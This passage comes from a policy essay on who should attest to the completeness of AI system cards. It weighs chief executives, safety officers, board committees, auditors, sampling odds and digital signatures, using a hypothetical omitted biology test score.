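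If the committee had sided with the product manager, the biology team would have needed another route to the signer. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and can choose a recipient who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, but otherwise updates it once a quarter. Quarterly updates are too slow for a dispute about a card due next week, and leaving out a score might not breach the policy. An officer should receive every unresolved objection, in the objector's own words, before signing an attestation.

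The chief executive now has the card, the register, the statements and any objections. He or she could usefully ask the biology team whether it stopped at 48 because it ran out of ideas or out of time. If it ran out of time, clause 4 requires the card to disclose that.

The company keeps all these records, including old drafts, so that a regulator can reconstruct what the signer saw. Routine engineering can accidentally destroy evidence. Not For Private Gain reports that when OpenAI rebuilt an internal service its agents had crashed, the rebuild erased the agents' message board.

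### Who should sign?

Executives do sometimes put their names to public reports about AI. Anthropic (2026) opened its *Public Benefit Report* with a foreword by its president, Daniela Amodei, who writes that the company owes the public "an honest accounting of our work". But a foreword doesn't commit her to the report's completeness. The main candidates to sign an attestation have different strengths:

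| Signer | What they can know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Almost anything in the company, if they ask | Little time and a strong interest in the launch |
| Safety officer | Test results, internal disputes and the reasons for a release | May be defending their own decision |
| Board committee | What managers and advisers bring to it | Part-time members who rely on briefings |

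At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is the obvious safety officer to sign. According to GovAI, the role dates from the first version of the company's policy. The officer now approves decisions to develop and release models, reviews major contracts and receives reports of non-compliance, so probably nobody would be better placed to hear about the 48. But the officer would also have approved the release that the card is meant to justify.

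The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the members of the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell. Anthropic notes that Liddell used to be finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, jobs that involve certifying accounts. The full board normally sees a risk report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Directors could attest that they had read the internal criticism and asked about it, but hardly that no result was missing.

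If a chief executive signed a false card, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to respond through the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but can't dismiss the chief executive directly.

American law requires a company's chief executive, finance chief and a majority of its directors to sign its registration statement for selling shares to the public. Anthropic filed its statement, the long *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October. Its leaders would therefore find it hard to argue that nobody can take personal responsibility for a document of that length.

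OpenAI gives its board committee more direct power. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and Fortune (2025) reports that the committee can halt a release it finds unsafe. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to Not For Private Gain. He added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed other models.

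The committee might still never hear about the 48 if a manager left it out of the briefing the committee receives. OpenAI said in 2024 that senior managers would brief the committee on evaluations for major releases, The Decoder reported. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Since 2025, the committee has gained a member well qualified to question an evaluation, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

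OpenAI's latest account of the process leaves some doubt about how much the committee sees. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. Before attesting to anything, a committee member would want that wording changed from "may" to "must".

The chief executive is probably the best person to sign the attestation, because they can order a full search and delay the launch. The safety officer could separately attest that the register is complete, and the board committee could attest that it read the objections and got answers. Asking all of them to sign the same statement would be worse, since each could assume somebody else had checked.

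### Proposals for certification and audits

The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes combining personal certification with independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It would also forbid companies from shifting responsibility to an AI system by treating it as a legal person, which should stop an officer from blaming the model for a false statement. Requiring only the certification would be cheaper, but the officer would have no internal controls to rely on and no outside check.

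ARI's proposal relies more on the government. Each developer would name an officer responsible for maintaining and carrying out its safety framework. Government examiners would test models and inspect safety practices from the start, with a standing team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. ARI points out that such inspections can reveal that an evaluation never took place. Private verifiers would take on some of the work only after officials had certified that there were enough qualified ones. Examiners could question the named officer, but that officer would be responsible for the framework, not the contents of a system card.

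*Frontier AI auditing* proposes that auditors use secure access to non-public information to verify a company's claims and evaluate its systems and practices. Each audit would have an assurance level, so that readers know how much confidence to place in its findings. Level 1 would be the baseline, and level 2 a near-term goal for leading developers. The paper treats the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own safety work, and this warning also applies to an officer's attestation, which is a form of self-certification.

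Auditors have their own reasons to be lenient. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to schemes, including the FRONTIER Act's, in which developers choose and pay the bodies that assess them. It argues instead for compulsory liability insurance, under which insurers would lose money if they underestimated the risk. An insurer would probably want an officer to sign for the facts in the application, because it would use them to set the premium.

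*Frontier AI auditing* proposes keeping the auditors but limiting their financial dependence on clients, imposing cooling-off periods and creating a body to oversee them. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are partly similar, in that reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and the trust must approve them. But the policy requires a full external review only when the trust requests one, or when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

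### Why an auditor can miss the 48

Suppose that an auditor draws 30 test runs at random from the developer's computer logs and checks whether each one appears in the register. If 5% of all runs are missing from the register, the auditor will probably notice:

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

But if the developer has kept only one run out of the register, and the logs contain 2,000, the chance of drawing it is tiny:

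30 ÷ 2,000 = 1.5%

Sampling is therefore good at exposing careless records but bad at finding one hidden score. The biology team already knows about the 48, and an officer who faces a penalty has a reason to ask them. But the officer might sincerely believe that the register is complete when 5% of it is missing. Sampling is more likely to reveal that gap, so attestation and audit work better together.

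An officer's signature and an audit can weaken each other. If the officer signs because the auditor found nothing, and the auditor relied on the officer's word that it had seen everything, nobody has checked whether the auditor saw everything. The officer should therefore attest to what the company gave the auditor, and the auditor should test that claim against the logs.

If an auditor had permanent access to every log and published its own findings, its work could replace much of the attestation. An officer's attestation is a poor substitute for an audit, because an officer can't give an independent opinion of the company's reasoning. METR, for example, questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

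### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature solves a narrower problem, which is detecting changes made to the card after the officer signs it. Software reduces the file to a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes if anybody alters even one digit. It then uses the officer's secret key to turn the hash into a signature that anyone can check with a matching public key. If somebody later changes the 25 in the card to 24, the check fails.

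A successful check shows that the file hasn't changed and that someone with the officer's key, possibly an assistant, signed it. It doesn't show that the contents are true, so a card that omits the 48 would pass.

The same technique could protect the register. If the developer sent the register's hash to an outside body every night, it couldn't later delete the 48 and pretend it had never been entered. The developer could still run a test without recording it, so the team leaders' statements have to cover unrecorded results.

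### Expertise, speed and change

Few chief executives could judge a virology test, but few who certify company accounts could have prepared them either. A layperson can check most of what the draft covers, such as whether every team leader signed, how many scores crossed a threshold and who objected. The lack of expertise matters more for elicitation, because only a specialist can tell whether a score of 48 is close to the model's limit. The executive would have to rely on the biology team for that, and should get a second opinion from outside the team when a score is near a threshold. A safety case, which OpenAI says it has introduced, would also help, because the executive could question its argument without being able to run the experiment.

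Frequent releases would make signing a burden. If a developer released 12 models a year and each attestation took 25 hours, the SEC's estimate for the sworn statements of 2002, the annual total would be:

12 × 25 = 300 hours

That is less than eight working weeks for one person, and staff would do most of it, though a first attempt would surely take longer. Minor releases could use a shorter form, in which the officer attests that an earlier card still gives a fair picture apart from listed changes. Anthropic similarly requires an extra risk analysis for a public release only if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. But Google's claim that Gemini 3 Pro's evaluations still covered the updated Deep Think shows how a company might apply such a rule too broadly, so the officer should also have to attest that the release is minor.

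A model can also change after release, even if its weights stay the same, because developers adjust its filters, instructions and tools. The attestation should therefore identify these as well as the model version. The developer could rerun a small set of tests after each adjustment and ask for a new signature if the results changed materially. For example, if a new filter raised the score with safeguards on from 22 to 41, the signed card would still accurately describe the model on 26 February, but customers would need a new one.
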